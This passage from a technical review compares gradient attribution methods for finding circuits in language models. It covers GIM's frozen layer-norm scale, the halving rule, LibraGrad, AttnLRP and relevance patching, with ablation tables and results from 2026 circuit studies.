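For the two smallest models, the same table also includes exact edge patching, which replaces each edge separately and reruns the model, so its scores contain no approximation error. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, it reaches 2.30, slightly above GIM. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, however, these exact single-edge scores produced much worse circuits than GIM's deliberately altered gradient, with results of 1.21 against 2.02 on names and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple choice.

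### Switching the freeze on and off

Edin and colleagues tested the frozen scale separately on input tokens. In one test they restored the normalization derivative in the complete method, GIM, and in another they added only the freeze to a plain gradient. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, restoring the derivative cut GIM's comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36 in Llama-3.2 1B and from 0.59 to 0.37 in Gemma-2 2B, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.67 in Qwen-2.5 3B.

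These are the averages over all six datasets, which cover question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech:

| Model | Plain gradient | Plain + freeze | GIM without freeze | GIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

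Within GIM, the freeze clearly helps four of the five models. Restoring the derivative lowers comprehensiveness in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and raises it in six, five of them in Qwen-2.5 3B. It worsens sufficiency in 29 of the 30. In Qwen-2.5 3B, freezing therefore usually makes GIM better at identifying the tokens the model can do without, but slightly worse at identifying the ones that matter most. The results do not show why this model differs.

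The second and third columns compare a plain gradient with and without the normalization derivative, with nothing else changed. The single-patch experiments lacked this comparison. Freezing alone helps only slightly more often than it hurts, improving comprehensiveness in 16 combinations and worsening it in 13, with the same counts for sufficiency. It tends to help on Gemma and Llama and to hurt on both Qwen models.

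Most of the benefit appears only in combination with the other changes, mainly the halving rule. Leaving out the softmax change barely affects the averages, but leaving out the halving rule is worse than leaving out the freeze in every model except Llama-3.2 1B. In Gemma-2 2B, leaving out the halving rule lowers the average from 0.56 to 0.21.

A likely reason is that the two errors partly mask each other. If a gated MLP multiplies two roughly linear branches, an ordinary gradient gives the route through it about twice the proper attribution for a change along the direction of the residual stream vector. The full gradient removes everything in that direction at each normalization layer, including the doubled part. Freezing the scale lets it through, so a route that crosses ten such MLPs could be overweighted by a factor of up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. This would explain why freezing without halving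 is so erratic, but not why it is less of a problem in Llama than in Qwen.

It is unclear how far these results apply to circuits. Edin and colleagues used tokens because the tests take less compute, and they argue that the gains should transfer because the backward pass is the same. But the gradient for a token passes back through every layer of the model, whereas the gradient for an edge near the end crosses only a few normalization layers. In a separate layer-by-layer test on three models, GIM did much better than EAP-IG in the early layers but slightly worse in the middle and late ones. An advantage measured at the embeddings could therefore be larger than the advantage in later layers.

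### Earlier tests on classifiers and images

Evidence for freezing the scale from tests that remove many tokens at once dates to 2022, three years before GIM. Ali and colleagues tested the normalization rule, which freezes the scale, on its own, the attention rule on its own, and both together. Their main test replaces every token with an "unknown" marker, then restores the real tokens from most to least relevant according to their scores. The result is the average probability of the correct class along the way, so a good ranking scores high.

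Freezing only the normalization scale did better than the plain gradient on all nine datasets. The score rose from 0.847 to 0.907 on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, and from 0.652 to 0.735 on a set of tweets for emotion recognition. Freezing only the scale also did better than freezing only the attention weights on every dataset, and freezing both raised the score by at most another 0.015. The frozen scale also did better on all nine datasets in a second test, which removes the tokens with the smallest absolute attribution scores and measures how much the logits change.

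This result is clearer than any in the GIM experiments, and it conflicts with the near-tie for freezing alone in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The models are probably the main difference. Ali and colleagues studied text classifiers and two graph models that predate large chat models, and such classifiers generally had no gated MLPs. If freezing alone is unreliable because of double counting in gated MLPs, that problem would have mattered much less in the models they studied.

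In 2024, Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad, which combines the frozen scale with frozen attention weights, frozen activation gates and halved products. They hid parts of an image from the most to the least important and recorded how badly the model's predictions suffered, with a higher score for more damage. In an ablation on one vision transformer, EVA2-S, the complete method scored 71.7 and the ordinary gradient 48.0:

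| Normalization scale | Attention weights | Deletion score |
|---|---|---:|
| constant | constant | 71.7 |
| constant | variable | 65.2 |
| variable | constant | 49.9 |
| variable | variable | 61.2 |

The other rules stay in place in all four rows. Restoring the normalization derivative alone removes almost all of the gain, which led Mehri and colleagues to call normalization the most significant factor. But when the attention derivative is restored, the normalization rule adds only 4 points instead of 22. As with GIM, the benefit of freezing the scale depends on what the rest of the backward pass does. On their other main measure, how well the scores match the outline of the object in the picture, the normalization and attention rules matter about equally.

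AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published the same year, also holds the scale constant and splits the credit for products, but it lets attention vary. It performs about as well as GIM on tokens. Edin and colleagues compared the two on five Llama and Qwen models, where GIM had the higher comprehensiveness in 17 of 30 cases and AttnLRP in nine. On images, Mehri and colleagues report an average deletion score over seven models of 44.9 for AttnLRP and 30.7 for multiplying the input by the gradient. Both comparisons change several rules at once, so they give little evidence about the effect of the normalization derivative alone.

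### Why GIM can win here and lose on single patches

GIM leads the circuit benchmark, but Zhang and Wang found that it had larger errors than plain attribution patching on single patches in 12 of 13 cases. These results are compatible because scores can be perfect for single effects but poor for choosing a circuit, as the exact edge patching row shows, and the reverse is just as possible.

The measures also test different properties of the scores. Zhang and Wang's main error measure depends on size, so a method that doubles every score does badly on it. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and CPR depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding the same number to each changes nothing. At one normalization layer, the full gradient differs from the frozen one by $f(x)$ times each component's overlap with the stream. If all the overlaps were equal, the two gradients would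 give identical results on these three measures, even if one of them badly misjudged the size of every effect.

Order isn't the whole explanation, because GIM also ranked heads less accurately in Zhang and Wang's tests. But those tests treated the ranking by individual effect as correct, and GIM's softmax change is designed to depart from that ranking. When another head can take over a head's work, removing either one alone has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. GIM is meant to rank such heads high, which counts as an error in tests of individual effects and a success in tests that remove many components at once.

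The softmax change also limits what either result shows about normalization. It may account for most of GIM's extra error on single patches, since Zhang and Wang describe only that part of their implementation. It did very little on tokens, where the changes were tested separately. The single-patch result should not be read as evidence against the frozen scale, or the benchmark table as evidence for it.

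Edin and colleagues say that the right estimate for attention depends on the causal question. If an intervention would change several interacting attention scores, the joint effect should be estimated, and otherwise the individual effect. They admit that they "naively assumed" all the interacting scores would always change. In a deep model it is hard to know in advance which later scores an early change will affect, and they leave a better way of choosing between the two estimates to future work.

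The same reasoning applies to the normalization scale, but the answer is easier to work out because, at a single layer, you can calculate the stream's new length exactly from the vectors involved. Changing one small component leaves the rest of the stream in place to be rescaled, while replacing most of the stream leaves little of the original to rescale.

### Relevance patching in 2026 circuit studies

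Several circuit studies from 2026 use relevance patching, which freezes the layer norm scale, and then check the result by ablating many components at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses relevance patching mainly because integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models and need many backward passes. The researchers compared the two methods on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Each method ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences. On held-out sentences, the researchers kept the top neurons and set all the others to their average activations, and also did the reverse.

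About 200 neurons chosen by relevance patching were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing their activations with averages removed nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, although it used ten backward passes and relevance patching used only one. It interpolated each activation directly, which gives the exact effect of a single patch with enough steps. As in the benchmark, the method aimed at single effects did worse when many components were tested together.

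Arora and colleagues also report that relevance patching is the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. GIM's results don't include relevance patching, so they don't show which of the two is better. Their version of relevance patching also freezes attention weights and activation gates and halves products, so its success is evidence for these changes together with its treatment of layer norm.

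*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows the same grammatical skill through the training of Pythia models, but uses relevance patching more cautiously, as a "hypothesis generator". A set of top-ranked neurons counts only if averaging their activations removes at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and if swapping in activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number moves the preference at least halfway. With this kind of check, a poor ranking makes the circuit larger than necessary, but it can't make an ineffective set pass.

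Yao and colleagues also repeated the ranking for the fully trained Pythia-1B using integrated gradients with eight steps. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 on both lists, so the choice of gradient hardly mattered for the strongest neurons on this task. The agreement may not extend much further down the lists. When they instead changed whether the gradient could flow through other MLPs, the rankings with and without that change shared 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024.

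*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found far weaker agreement. It ran relevance patching and EAP-IG on six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits they found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

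That can't be attributed to the frozen scale alone, because the methods differ in other ways. EAP-IG averages its gradients over blends of the two prompts, while relevance patching took its gradient from the corrupted prompt alone. They also treat attention and activation functions differently. With either method, the study's main conclusion held that circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to a task than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. The study gives scalability as its reason for using both methods. It also describes relevance patching as a closer approximation to the effects of actually patching activations. That claim is about single effects, but the study judges the circuits by setting all their components to zero together.
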